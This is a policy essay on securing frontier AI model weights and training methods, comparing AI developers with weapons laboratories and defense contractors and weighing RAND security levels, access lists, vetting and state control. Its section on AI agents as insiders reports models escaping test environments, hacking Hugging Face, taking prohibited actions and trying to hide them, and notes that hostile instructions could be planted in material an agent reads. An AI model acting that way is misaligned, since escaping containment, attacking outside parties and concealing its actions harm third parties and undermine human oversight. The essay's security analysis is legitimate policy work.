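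These objections weaken the claim that imitation no longer saves time or money, but they do much less to weaken the claim that a thief needs skill to use what it steals. About 18 years passed between the F-35 thefts of 2007 and the J-35's catapult launch, and during that time China invested heavily in its own engines and engineers. Nobody outside China can say how much longer the work would have taken without the stolen files. The files may have become more useful for a while as Chinese engineers learned enough to understand them.

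### When a theft is worth most

A stolen secret is worth most to a thief who can use it without further skill. The information that hackers took from RSA in 2011 helped someone get into Lockheed's network about two months later. Fighter drawings take far more skill to use. The plutonium bomb design falls between the two because Soviet scientists could understand and check it but still had to build reactors and factories.

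A stolen secret is also worth more to a thief that already has everything else it needs to use it. By the mid-1990s, China had been designing nuclear weapons for about 30 years, so a hint about making warheads smaller could have been useful right away. The same hint would be of little use to a country without nuclear material. Controls on materials and on information can therefore strengthen each other. After World War II, the United States and Britain tried to keep the Soviet Union from getting uranium, but the stolen design helped the Soviets make better use of the poor ore they had.

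Finally, a theft is worth more when a short lead matters. Saving two years on the first Soviet bomb may have mattered a great deal, while saving two years on a transport plane that will fly for decades changes little. Some historians think Stalin supported North Korea's invasion of the South in 1950 partly because he expected his new bomb to deter the United States from intervening. If they are right, the theft may have affected that decision, because even the lower estimates of the time it saved imply that Stalin would otherwise not yet have had a bomb.

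Owners can use the same conditions to rank their secrets before anyone steals them. The engineers who built a system are the best people to ask, because they know which parts a thief could use immediately and which took years to get right. But the engineers may underestimate a rival's abilities, as CIA analysts did with Soviet uranium, so an owner should also ask people who study that rival.

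## Comparing an AI developer with a weapons laboratory and a contractor

A thief who steals a finished AI model can use it almost at once. AI developers also hire, sell and earn money differently from weapons laboratories and defense contractors. Most of these differences make AI harder to protect.

| Feature | Weapons laboratory | Defense contractor | AI developer | Protecting AI is |
|---|---|---|---|---|
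| Secret | Designs that need scarce material and factories | Designs that need factories and skilled teams | A file that needs chips, and methods people can remember | Harder |
| Exposure | No public customers | Mostly government customers | Sells access to the public | Harder |
| People | Cleared staff | Cleared staff on classified work | International staff whom rivals recruit | Harder |
| Leverage | The government owns the site | Relies on government contracts | Can live on commercial revenue | Harder |
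| Law | Restricted Data | Classification and CUI rules | No special secrecy law by default | Harder |
| Pace | Secrets last decades | Secrets last years or decades | A model may lose its edge in months | Mostly easier |
| Insiders | Mainly people | Mainly people | People and AI agents | Harder |

### Weights and methods

Tschirhart and Stockton (2025) note in their AI Frontiers article *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?* that a model's weights can take up terabytes but are trivial to copy for anyone with unrestricted access. The copy works as well as the original, so a thief has much less need for the kind of unwritten skill that a country needs to build a fighter from a stolen design. The thief does need enough suitable chips, so export controls on chips can make stolen weights less useful, much as a shortage of uranium made the stolen bomb design less useful.

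An AI developer can know exactly which file to guard and where each copy is, whereas investigators in the W-88 case never found every place that held the lost information. Moving terabytes out of a network also takes time, which gives a watchful security team a chance to notice. But every data center that runs the model for customers needs access to a copy, so a successful product gives the developer more places to guard.

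Training methods are harder to keep track of. Situational Awareness, an essay that former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner self-published in June 2024 (Fortune, 2025), estimates that better methods reduce the computing power needed for a given result by a factor of about three each year. At that rate, a two-year lead in methods is worth about ten times as much computing power, and a four-year lead about a hundred times. Aschenbrenner thinks American export controls may triple Chinese developers' computing costs, so a leak of one year's improvements could offset that increase. This assumes that the thief can use the methods as well as their inventors can.

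Someone could explain many of these methods in a short conversation, which leaves no document to trace. Aschenbrenner points out that trading firms such as Jane Street have the same problem and still keep their secrets. People told him they could destroy their firm's edge by talking to a competitor for an hour. The example shows that private companies can protect such knowledge from competitors, but trading firms may never have faced a determined foreign intelligence service.

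### What customers can reach

Nobody can buy an American warhead and study it, but a foreign buyer of an aircraft can examine it closely. AI developers sell access to their models to almost anyone. A rival can collect a model's answers and train another model to imitate them, a process called distillation. This does not recover the original weights, but the imitation may be good enough that the rival doesn't need them. Tschirhart and Stockton report that OpenAI has suggested the Chinese company DeepSeek distilled OpenAI's o1 model. Researchers have also extracted parts of an OpenAI model by sending it queries.

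Sella Nevo, the lead author of a RAND report on protecting model weights, said that developers had no reliable way to put a model online and know that nobody could extract its weights. In cryptography, by contrast, decades of trial and error have shown that people can use a key 100 million times without revealing it.

A developer that holds back its best model keeps some of its lead, because an imitator can copy only what a released model does, and only after its release. Exponential View's *The classified frontier* (2026) therefore goes too far when it argues that containment is no longer feasible, on the grounds that a motivated rival can keep opening fake accounts.

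*OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (O'Brien, 2026) reports that in June 2026 each company limited a new model to a small group of customers under pressure from the Trump administration. The administration was worried about hacking, but having fewer customers also reduces the chances to imitate the models. A company that earns its money by selling access can't hold back its best products for long. OpenAI said that this kind of government control of access should not become "the long-term default."

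### People

Tschirhart and Stockton write that, by some measures, nearly half of the top AI researchers are originally from China. The figure is based on where researchers earned their undergraduate degrees and covers the whole field, so the share at any American company may differ. Still, AI developers would probably lose many of their best people if they adopted a rule like the one that keeps Chinese citizens out of the nonpublic areas of weapons laboratories.

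Rivals also recruit AI researchers openly. Aschenbrenner heard from friends that ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, had emailed senior job offers to almost everyone named on Google's paper about its Gemini model. The story is secondhand, but such emails are easy to send. A weapons designer who changed jobs would still have to keep Restricted Data secret under the Atomic Energy Act, whereas an AI researcher's obligations come mainly from an employment contract and trade secret law.

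AI researchers are also used to publishing. Their field published nearly everything until a few years ago, and according to Aschenbrenner the leading developers have only recently stopped publishing their main advances. He claimed in 2024 that thousands of people had access to the most important secrets, although probably only dozens needed the details of any one breakthrough. If he was right, developers could make their compartments much smaller without excluding anyone who needs access. They would then face Oppenheimer's problem, because a researcher may not know in advance which colleague's result will matter.

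### Contracts and leverage

The Energy Department can replace the company that runs Los Alamos, and DCSA can revoke a clearance that a small contractor needs to survive. An AI developer can afford to lose its government contracts. In July 2025, four AI companies signed Defense Department contracts worth up to $200 million each, according to Harris and Cho in *US Federal Government And Anthropic*. Anthropic, one of the four, then refused to let the department use its Claude models for fully autonomous weapons or mass domestic surveillance. In February 2026, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using the company's technology.

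Anthropic grew anyway. According to Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), it was worth almost $2 trillion when it went public that November, about 10,000 times the maximum value of the contract.

The government has stronger tools than canceling a contract. In March, the Defense Department designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two laws that let it bar other defense contractors from using Claude in their work for the department. A California judge called one designation "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). In September, a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other 2–1. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) explains that the court found it reasonable to fear that Claude might refuse to cooperate during a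 military operation, even if Anthropic meant no harm. Anthropic has challenged that ruling.

The dispute is about how the military may use the models, not how Anthropic guards them, but it suggests that the government can't raise a developer's security through contract terms as easily as it can an arms maker's. The government may also need the developer's help. In October, 17 former national security officials told the court that the Pentagon was still interested in Anthropic's Mythos model, which is good at finding software flaws, according to MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*.

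A developer with commercial revenue can pay for better security without waiting for Congress, and it has its own reasons to keep its secrets from competitors.

### Law

Information about nuclear weapons is "born secret," meaning it is classified from the moment it is created. No such rule applies by default to better methods of training AI models, so officials have improvised with other laws.

On June 12, 2026, the Commerce Department reportedly imposed export controls on two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. *OpenAI acquiesces to White House worries about GPT 5.6* (Combs, 2026) reports that Anthropic had to disable access for "any foreign national, whether inside the US or outside." Read literally, this could cover Anthropic's own foreign employees as well as its customers. Anthropic took both models offline, and the government lifted the last of the controls on June 30. The controls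 limited who could use the models, which is different from requiring a company to guard the weights.

An executive order that month set up a framework for agencies to vet advanced models for up to 30 days before release, but it describes developers' participation as voluntary. The Defense Production Act may let a president direct computing power to a government project, but *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) notes disagreement over whether such measures are feasible, especially without approval from Congress or the courts.

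### Pace

Some warhead design information stays sensitive for decades, but AI models become outdated much faster. Engadget's *OpenAI partners with US National Laboratories on research and nuclear weapon safety* reported that OpenAI agreed in January 2025 to install "o1 or another o-series model" at Los Alamos. By the time OpenAI delivered a model that May, it had moved on to o3, and by June 2026 it was releasing GPT-5.6. Delaying a thief by a year may therefore protect most of a model's commercial value.

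The pace of AI development also makes slow procedures less useful. A Top Secret clearance can take so long that a developer might replace a model before a new engineer is cleared to work on it. But some AI secrets still matter after a model is replaced. A good training method can improve every later model, and a model that finds software flaws may still be dangerous if criminals obtain it after its developer has built a better one.

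### AI agents as insiders

Background investigators look for debts, foreign ties and lies in a person's past, and the threat of prison deters some people who pass the check. Neither method works on an AI agent, a model that carries out tasks on computers with little supervision. Developers now run agents inside their own networks, where the agents can have some of the access that only staff used to have.

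In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that some of its models had escaped a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that runs a platform for sharing AI models. The test was meant to measure hacking ability, and OpenAI had prompted the models to attempt complex attacks, according to Daily Caller News Foundation's *OpenAI Admits AI Model Went Rogue in 'Unprecedented Cyber Incident'*. The models did roughly what the testers wanted, but they attacked a real company outside the test. In April, Anthropic's Mythos model also left its test environment, took prohibited actions and tried to cover them up, according to the same report.

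Neither incident, as reported, involved stolen weights or a foreign government. But an agent that can escape a test and break into another company's systems might also be able to reach protected files in its developer's network. A foreign intelligence service could try to exploit this by hiding instructions in material the agent reads, instead of recruiting an employee.

Agents are easier than people to control in some ways. A developer can log everything an agent does on the developer's computers, whereas the FBI spent years arguing over whether it could search Wen Ho Lee's computer. A developer can also test an agent repeatedly before giving it access, and cut off that access immediately. But tests help only if the agent behaves the same way outside them, and a developer may run thousands of copies of an agent that share a flaw.

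Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the Hugging Face incident was "the responsibility of the OpenAI management, not a bunch of agents" (Yildirim, 2026, *Treasury Secretary Says OpenAI Managers Are to Blame for Hugging Face Breach*). Under the rules for cleared contractors, a senior manager is likewise accountable for security.

### OpenAI's weights at Los Alamos

In May 2025, OpenAI delivered the weights of o3 to Los Alamos in locked metal briefcases, accompanied by armed guards. The laboratory installed the weights on its Venado supercomputer, according to Keating's (2026) Vox article, *What happened when they installed ChatGPT on a nuclear supercomputer*. Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) announced that by August, Venado was running o3 on a classified network for all three weapons laboratories.

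That copy of o3 was protected much like weapons data. But OpenAI also needed copies on its own servers to sell the model to the public, and stealing any one of them would be enough to obtain the model. The closed network mainly protects the laboratory's secrets, because scientists can give the model weapons data without sending any of it to OpenAI. However, moving Venado to the secure network cut off several research projects that had been using it.

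Such partnerships also create new targets. CSIS's *A Security Perspective on U.S. National Labs' AI Partnerships* warns that AI work often takes place on a laboratory's less protected systems, where an intruder looking for commercial secrets could also learn about work related to nuclear weapons. The government might mistake the intrusion for spying on nuclear systems and respond more forcefully. When laboratories improve their defenses, intruders have more reason to attack partners with weaker ones, as they attacked small defense suppliers.

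Under its 2026 agreement with the Defense Department, OpenAI runs the models in the cloud and keeps control of their safeguards, according to Outlook Business' *OpenAI Signs AI Deal with Pentagon, Secures 'Safety Stack' that Anthropic Couldn't*. The department therefore depends on OpenAI's security, whereas at Los Alamos the company depends on the laboratory's.

Los Alamos may eventually have secret models of its own. In a fact sheet, Los Alamos National Laboratory (2026) proposed using its weapons test data to build models comparable to the most advanced commercial ones. If someone could extract warhead design information from such a model's weights, the weights would probably count as Restricted Data. Homeland Security News Wire's *Three National Security Laboratories, One AI Model* reports that the three weapons laboratories have already trained a prototype together by exchanging weights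 while each kept its data on site. Sharing weights is safer than sharing the data, but it still carries some risk because weights can retain some of the training data.

Geoff Fairchild, a deputy director of the laboratory's AI office, doubts that AI is closely comparable to nuclear technology. He told Keating that only a few people understood early nuclear research and that the government could tightly control uranium and plutonium. Much AI work, by contrast, takes place in the open.

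### Aschenbrenner's argument from Los Alamos

Aschenbrenner argues from five premises that the comparison goes far enough to justify a government AI project with wartime secrecy. He had worked at OpenAI, one of the companies he criticized, but he was not a neutral witness. He has said that the company dismissed him in spring 2024, according to Dubach's *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*.

1. *AI will soon decide military power.* He thought developers could build artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches people at most mental work, by about 2027, and much more capable systems soon afterward. This is a forecast, and the rest of the argument depends on it. If AI turns out to be valuable but not decisive, wartime secrecy may cost more than it saves.

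2. *A theft could erase the American lead.* Aschenbrenner's worst case is that China steals a model that can do AI research just before such models begin to improve themselves quickly. He compares this to the Nazis getting an exact duplicate of every bomb made at Los Alamos. The Soviet Union got only a design and still needed four years, so if his forecast is right, stolen weights would be worth more than the atomic spies' information.

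3. *Developers cannot stop a determined state.* In 2024, he wrote that Google DeepMind, perhaps the best-protected developer, admitted to level 0 on a scale where even a chance against the most capable states required level 4. He also cites the indictment of a Google employee accused of copying AI code into a notes program and exporting it as PDF files. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) says all the leading American developers are "almost certainly" penetrated by China. Outsiders cannot check that claim, and security may have improved since 2024.

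4. *Secrecy works if it starts early enough.* In 1940, the physicist Leo Szilard persuaded Enrico Fermi not to publish measurements suggesting that graphite could work in a reactor. The next year, a German physicist measured graphite incorrectly and had no published result to compare with his own. Germany turned to heavy water, a choice that Aschenbrenner says doomed its bomb program. The case shows that withholding a paper can hurt a rival who relies on journals. It did not stop the Soviet Union, which had spies inside the project.

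5. *Only a government can provide enough protection.* An unnamed security expert estimated that China could probably steal the weights of an AGI even after a private crash program, if the theft were its top priority. Getting the chance of theft below 10 percent would take something close to a government project. Governments can vet people more intensively than companies can, threaten leakers with prison and draw on the NSA's knowledge of foreign hackers.

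*Situational Awareness* predicts in its section "IV. The Project" that the United States will have some form of government AGI project by 2027 or 2028. It expects the project to need data centers with no outside connections, guards comparable to those at military bases, secure rooms for researchers, and approval from several people before anyone can run code.

He also answers the objection that security slows research, arguing that the country is better off keeping 90 percent of the pace than losing everything to theft. The choice is rarely that extreme, but simple arithmetic supports him when the slowdown is modest. Suppose the country's advantage is its rate of progress multiplied by the share of that progress it keeps secret. Security that slows progress by 10 percent still increases the advantage if it raises the share kept secret from 50 percent to 56 percent. Rules that cut the pace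 in half would have to raise the share from 50 percent to 100 percent just to leave the advantage unchanged.

### Doubts about whether such security is attainable

Tschirhart and Stockton agree that the danger is serious but doubt that anyone could run a project like Los Alamos for AI today. Background checks can take months or years, and investigators might be unable to complete them for many of the Chinese-born researchers a project would want. Their account of the original project may set too high a standard for a new one. They write that the FBI rigorously checked the project's nearly 129,000 workers, which conflicts with Senator McMahon's 1950 statement about the bureau's wartime role.

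Wartime scientists also had few other places to do the same work. The policy researcher Dean Ball told Tschirhart and Stockton that top engineers ordered to live in rural North Dakota today would join a startup instead. Even a project that isolated its staff and its model weights would have no reliable way to protect a model once customers could use it over the internet.

The record of government laboratories is another problem for Aschenbrenner. Wartime Los Alamos had fences, censors and armed guards, but spies on its staff still gave away the plutonium bomb design. Aschenbrenner admits that the government's record is imperfect but argues that no one else has the necessary authority and expertise. Governments can also learn from failures. Anne Neuberger, the NSA's former risk chief, told Tschirhart and Stockton that after Edward Snowden's leaks, the agency began requiring two people to approve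 high-risk tasks and monitored its staff for unusual behavior.

Nevo thinks critics exaggerate how many people would have to follow such rules. Most work at an AI developer does not require direct access to the full weights of its best model, so only small groups would need the strictest controls. Limiting access to those groups would make the weights much easier to protect, but it would do less to protect training methods, which many researchers know without ever accessing the weights. Aschenbrenner thinks the methods need strict protection years before the weights do.

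## Applying each security practice to an AI developer

If Nevo is right that only small groups at an AI developer need direct access to the full weights of its best model, the developer can reserve the strictest defense practices for those groups. How strict the practices need to be depends on which thieves the developer wants to stop.

### RAND's five security levels

RAND researchers led by Nevo (2024) sorted attackers into five categories by resources and skill and described five security levels, each with a sample set of protections. They interviewed 32 people, including security staff at AI companies and national security officials. They concentrated on weights because a thief who has them needs little else to use the model. Training GPT-4 reportedly cost $78 million, but running a model costs an estimated half a cent or less per thousand tokens, the pieces of words that a model processes.

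The top two levels are for defense against capable states. In their 2025 study of security rules, Mitch and colleagues propose standards that aim for Levels 3 and 4 to defend against skilled state hackers. They would require the equivalent of Level 5 for models that analyze Secret and Top Secret data.

The measures for Levels 2 through 4 include four independent layers of security, vetting of investors, and regular attempts by the developer's own testers to steal the weights. They also include prioritizing leak prevention over other organizational goals, which would be hard for a company racing to release products. Level 5 may not have been achievable in 2025, because engineers had not yet made tamper-resistant hardware good enough for that level or scaled it up for frontier models.

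### Small access lists

An AI developer could limit access to its model weights to a capped list of named people, as special access programs do, and count system administrators toward the cap. Unlike a weapons laboratory, it can also let people use a model without letting them copy it. Most uses of the weights don't require being able to read the whole file, according to RAND, so the developer can route them through interfaces that resist copying. The list would then need to include only the people who maintain the storage and those interfaces, and two of them should have to approve any copy.

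Shorter access lists reduce the chance that someone on them will be compromised. If each person with access has an independent 1 in 1,000 chance of being compromised, whether through a bribe, a threat or a stolen password, then the chance of at least one compromise among n people is 1 − 0.999ⁿ.

| People with access | Chance of at least one compromise |
|---|---|
| 3,000 | 95% |
| 300 | 26% |
| 30 | 3% |

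The 1 in 1,000 rate is invented, and nobody knows the real one. The rate also needs a time period. If it is per person per year, a list of 30 people has about a 14 percent chance of at least one compromise over five years.

In practice, the risks are not independent. An adversary with only 30 people to approach can put more effort into each. If that extra effort raised each person's risk to 1 in 100, the chance of a compromise would be 26 percent, the same as for 300 people at the original rate.

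Colleagues also share weaknesses. One flaw in a login system could expose everyone on the list, and one spy may recruit relatives, as Julius Rosenberg did with David Greenglass. If the average risk per person stays the same, such links lower the chance that anyone is compromised but raise the chance that, if someone is, many others are too. Copies of one AI agent are an extreme case of shared weaknesses.

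Short access lists shouldn't hurt hiring much, because most recruits would never need to be on one. They would slow some work, for example when a system fails at night and the only engineer awake isn't on the list. Warning signs would be a list that only grows, or emergency access that lasts for months.

Compartmentalization is the best security practice to copy for protecting model weights. It works less well for methods, because many researchers need to know them and Oppenheimer's objection to small compartments still applies.

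### Vetting

The cases of the wartime spies at Los Alamos suggest that vetting should check a person's story against records and witnesses, and cover technicians as well as famous scientists. A private employer has less access to such records than a government. Mitch and colleagues suggest that the government help developers screen applicants and monitor employees after hiring, as it already helps screen transportation workers.

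Developers should not copy the practice of excluding people by nationality, because that would send some of the field's best researchers to competitors, possibly in China. Even without a ban, checks could delay many Chinese-born applicants.

A full clearance would delay new engineers for months, so a developer should vet only the people on its access lists and let others start work immediately.

One sign that vetting is failing is a growing number of people who handle model weights on temporary approval. Another is that it rejects people mainly because of where they were born, which would resemble the nationality ban it was supposed to avoid. Vetting is worthwhile for a few dozen or a few hundred people, but extending it to the whole company would probably drive away more talent than the extra protection justifies.

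### Company clearance

Under the facility clearance system, one senior manager is accountable for security, and the government examines foreign owners and sends inspectors. All three practices could apply to AI developers, and RAND's measures already include vetting investors. But a developer with large commercial revenue can turn down government contracts that carry such conditions, so a law would have to tie the requirements to the model instead of a contract.

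Mitch and colleagues propose basing security requirements on the amount of computation used in training. Their strictest tier covers developers of models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, who would have to plan a defense against state hackers. A fixed threshold would soon become outdated. If methods improve at the pace Aschenbrenner estimates, a developer could match such a model two years later with about 10<sup>25</sup> operations. That developer would fall in the middle tier, which doesn't require a plan for defending against state hackers.

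Much of the burden of a company clearance would fall on fundraising, because some foreign investors would have to give up influence or not invest. Inspections would take more time from security staff than from researchers, though a small developer may have no security staff to spare. DCSA's experience suggests watching for overdue inspections and outdated ownership records. A company clearance is worth copying if Congress also pays for enough inspectors, because without them a developer could keep its approval for years after its security had declined.

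### Network rules with outside checks

Developers should not rely on scoring their own security, as defense contractors long did. Mitch and colleagues report a similar problem in health care, where federal officials mostly trusted organizations to assess their own protection of patient records. When the officials began auditing a sample of them, they found widespread failures to comply.

Outside checks can fail too. In the payment card industry, some of the scanning tools used to check companies missed known flaws, so companies with serious weaknesses sometimes received certificates. "Compliance doesn't equal security," Kirsten Davies of the Pentagon said in September 2026, according to MeriTalk's *DOD Codifies Pause of CMMC Phase 2*. She also said that CMMC did not address how to protect a manufacturing line. An AI security rule written for office computers could similarly fail to cover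 the clusters of chips used to train models.

The better test of a developer's security is to try to steal its model weights. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency once spent eight months testing a federal agency's defenses by imitating a state's hackers, while commercial testers typically spend two or three months. The government couldn't test tens of thousands of defense suppliers this way, but there are few frontier developers, so it could test each of them regularly. It could also keep the 72-hour deadline for reporting real intrusions.

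Closing the gaps that testers find may mean replacing hardware or interrupting a training run, and tighter network restrictions slow everyday research. The testing should have little effect on hiring, except that developers would compete for the same security engineers. The program is failing if a developer scores well on paper but testers keep getting in. It is also a bad sign if testers never find anything and the developer has told them which systems to leave alone. Of all the practices, testing gives outsiders the most direct evidence of whether the weights are safe.

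### Threat sharing

Developers could join a program like the one for defense contractors. Mitch and colleagues found two problems to fix first. Companies have so many government contacts that they don't know whom to call, and one industry expert complained that agencies share too many technical details that firms can find for themselves. The expert wanted more analysis for executives on questions such as whether states are targeting frontier models and how seriously.

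The study recommends both a single lead agency for AI developers and unclassified summaries that leave out how spies learned of a threat. Giving a few employees security clearances would allow fuller discussion, but those employees could not share everything they learned with the colleagues who run the network.

Threat sharing is easy to recommend because it should barely affect research or hiring, but it does little by itself. In a 2019 survey cited in the study, fewer than one in five respondents named a government program as their main source of threat information. A developer can tell that sharing is failing if its analysts already knew most of what they receive, as happened in the early internet provider pilot. Sending more data could make this worse by making the useful warnings harder to find.

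### Leak investigation

The Wen Ho Lee case shows that investigators should establish what leaked and list everyone who had it before choosing a suspect. An AI developer can prepare to investigate a leak of model weights by logging every attempt to read or copy the file and getting employees' written consent to searches of their work computers.

It is harder to tell whether a method was stolen. A foreign model may use a similar technique because of a leak, a published paper, independent discovery or a former employee's memory. Experts would have to rule out the innocent explanations first, as the 1995 panel tried to do with China's warheads. The developer also has no power to search a home or follow a foreign intelligence officer, so it should decide in advance when to call the FBI.

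Logging need not slow research much, but a clumsy investigation could lead many employees to quit. AI developers employ many people who might fear being singled out for their ethnicity, as Lee's supporters believed he was. Two clear signs of failure are naming a suspect before completing the list of possible sources and using a leak inquiry to find employees who reported safety problems. The strictest option in Mitch and colleagues' study would let employees report violations confidentially to a regulator and would forbid retaliation.

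A developer should prepare its logs, consent forms and FBI contacts now, because it can't create past records after a theft.

### Four ways to enforce the rules

A developer could adopt every one of these practices and drop them when a rival pulled ahead. To find ways to prevent this, Mitch and colleagues studied American security rules in fields such as nuclear power, electricity, chemicals and health care. They also interviewed 17 people from government, the AI industry and cybersecurity in early 2025. They identified four essentials, which were capacity, requirements, verification and enforcement.

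They then compared four options for AI.

| Option | Security | Likely compliance | Burden on developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| A law covering all high-risk developers | High | High | High |
| Approval to sell to federal agencies | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| Certification by an industry body | Medium-low | Medium-low | Low |
| Voluntary cooperation with government | Low | Low | Low |

A law could apply to developers that don't want government business, and it could punish those that break it. The study's example fines for the worst violations start at $10 million and rise by $5 million a day. Fines of that size would have little effect on a company as valuable as Anthropic, so the threat to suspend training would matter more.

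Federal approval would be quicker to set up but would cover only developers that choose to sell to the government, and strict rules might persuade them not to. An industry body would know the technology best, but it might set weak standards to keep its members. Voluntary cooperation would help with particular problems, such as testing and threat warnings, without imposing common rules.

The ranking rests on the researchers' reasoned judgment because they had too little public data on thefts and breaches to say which rules produced the best security. They also spoke with relatively few current employees of AI developers, and some federal experts were reluctant to talk during the change of administration.

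### Testing the ranking against the 2026 suspension

The study cites CMMC's outside assessments as a correction to unreliable self-reporting, but the Department of Defense has since suspended them. CMMC most resembles the second option because it works through government contracts, and the suspension is consistent with that option's middling score for compliance.

The suspension also supports the study's emphasis on capacity. *Pentagon Needs More CMMC Third-Party Assessors to Increase Compliance Rates* (Host, 2026) reported that the program had around 100 assessment organizations in May 2026 and that experts said it needed thousands.

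Two of the department's reasons for the suspension apply only weakly to frontier AI. A few assessment teams could cover all the leading developers, and those developers could easily afford the fees. Outside assessments also seem to account for only about a third of the cost. MeriTalk reported that the Small Business Administration estimated the cost at $593,800 for a small firm that needs an outside assessment and about $388,600 for one that can assess itself, though the two groups of firms may differ in other ways.

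The department's third reason, wanting faster access to new suppliers, applies strongly to AI. Officials who want the newest model may waive or postpone a check that delays it. The ranking gives too little weight to this risk because it is based on how each option would work if the government stayed committed to it.

Even a law, the highest-ranked option, can lapse. The law authorizing the government's security program for high-risk chemical plants expired in 2023, and officials can no longer enforce the program. A law for AI would therefore need permanent authority and steady funding to deserve its high score.

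### The argument over state control

Jason Ross Arnold (2025), in *High-Risk AI Models Need Military-Grade Security*, argues that the government should take charge of protecting the most dangerous models, mainly because a commercial company cannot defend itself against a determined foreign state. He is a political scientist who has written about the harms of excessive government secrecy, so he isn't a natural supporter of classification. He also thinks the work must start early, because secure data centers and supply chains take years to build while models improve in months.

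Arnold cites a 2025 report by the company Gladstone AI on attacks that could paralyze a data center for less than $20,000. The report also describes a way to reconstruct a small model's architecture from the power its hardware uses. Companies may struggle to prevent such attacks alone if they depend on Chinese parts or need classified information about how the attacks work.

He proposes sorting models into three tiers by risk, which stops short of a full Manhattan Project. Low-risk models would stay unregulated. Medium-risk models would have to undergo safety evaluations, and their developers would have to protect the most sensitive secrets. The highest tier would have government-audited data centers, cleared staff, and a classification system that treats the models and the methods for building them as state secrets. The government would help pay for these measures.

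Mitch and colleagues warn that strict security rules could slow research and give an advantage to foreign developers that don't face them. Large companies could absorb the cost more easily than new ones, and officials may lack the expertise to keep requirements current. Arnold's tiers reduce these problems by leaving most AI work alone, but they would still apply the strictest rules to the research where a lead matters most.

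Requiring clearances would also shrink the pool of people who could do that research. This loss could outweigh the security gained if the United States leads in AI mainly because it attracts the best people.

The concern about government power is harder to answer with tiers. If methods become state secrets, fewer scientists, journalists and members of Congress can check how the government uses the resulting models. Officials missed trouble in the A-12 aircraft program, which few outsiders were allowed to examine. A regulator that can halt a developer's training could also use that power in unrelated disputes, such as the one over military use of Claude.

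The case is therefore stronger for state help than for state ownership of the secrets. Agencies can test networks, share intelligence and screen a small number of employees without classifying the whole field. Classification is easier to justify if a model poses a danger comparable to a weapon's, but someone outside the project would still need authority to inspect it.

### What has been adopted or proposed

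*FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513* (United States Congress, 2025) is the closest existing measure to a defense security program for AI. This section of the annual defense authorization act, which became law in December 2025, orders the Department of Defense to develop a security framework for the AI systems it acquires and to make contractors follow it. The framework covers the model weights, source code, training data, and methods used to develop a system. Its strictest requirements must provide protection similar to that of national security systems.

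The law tells the department to build on existing programs, including CMMC, as far as feasible, so the new framework may have the same weakness in outside checking. The department must also weigh the cost of slowing AI development against the security benefits. A developer can avoid the requirements by not selling to the department, and the law does not protect AI that the department never acquires. A neighboring provision, Section 1512, requires a security policy for all AI used within the department, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act*.

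The department had to give Congress a progress report on Section 1513 by June 16, 2026. Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026), in *The NDAA*, contrast the law's balancing test with a January memo in which the defense secretary wrote that "speed wins." They expect the department to favor speed and think Congress may have to press it to take the risks seriously.

Other measures depend on cooperation. The NSA has run an AI Security Center since 2023, mainly for the defense industry, and some leading developers share information on threats and weaknesses through an industry group, the Frontier Model Forum. Several developers have published security plans, but each chose its own mix of standards. In 2025, members of Congress proposed the Advanced AI Security Readiness Act, which would have the NSA's center write a security guide for highly sensitive AI systems. The White House accord of September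 2026 is voluntary, so it cannot make a developer keep protections that the developer later finds too costly.
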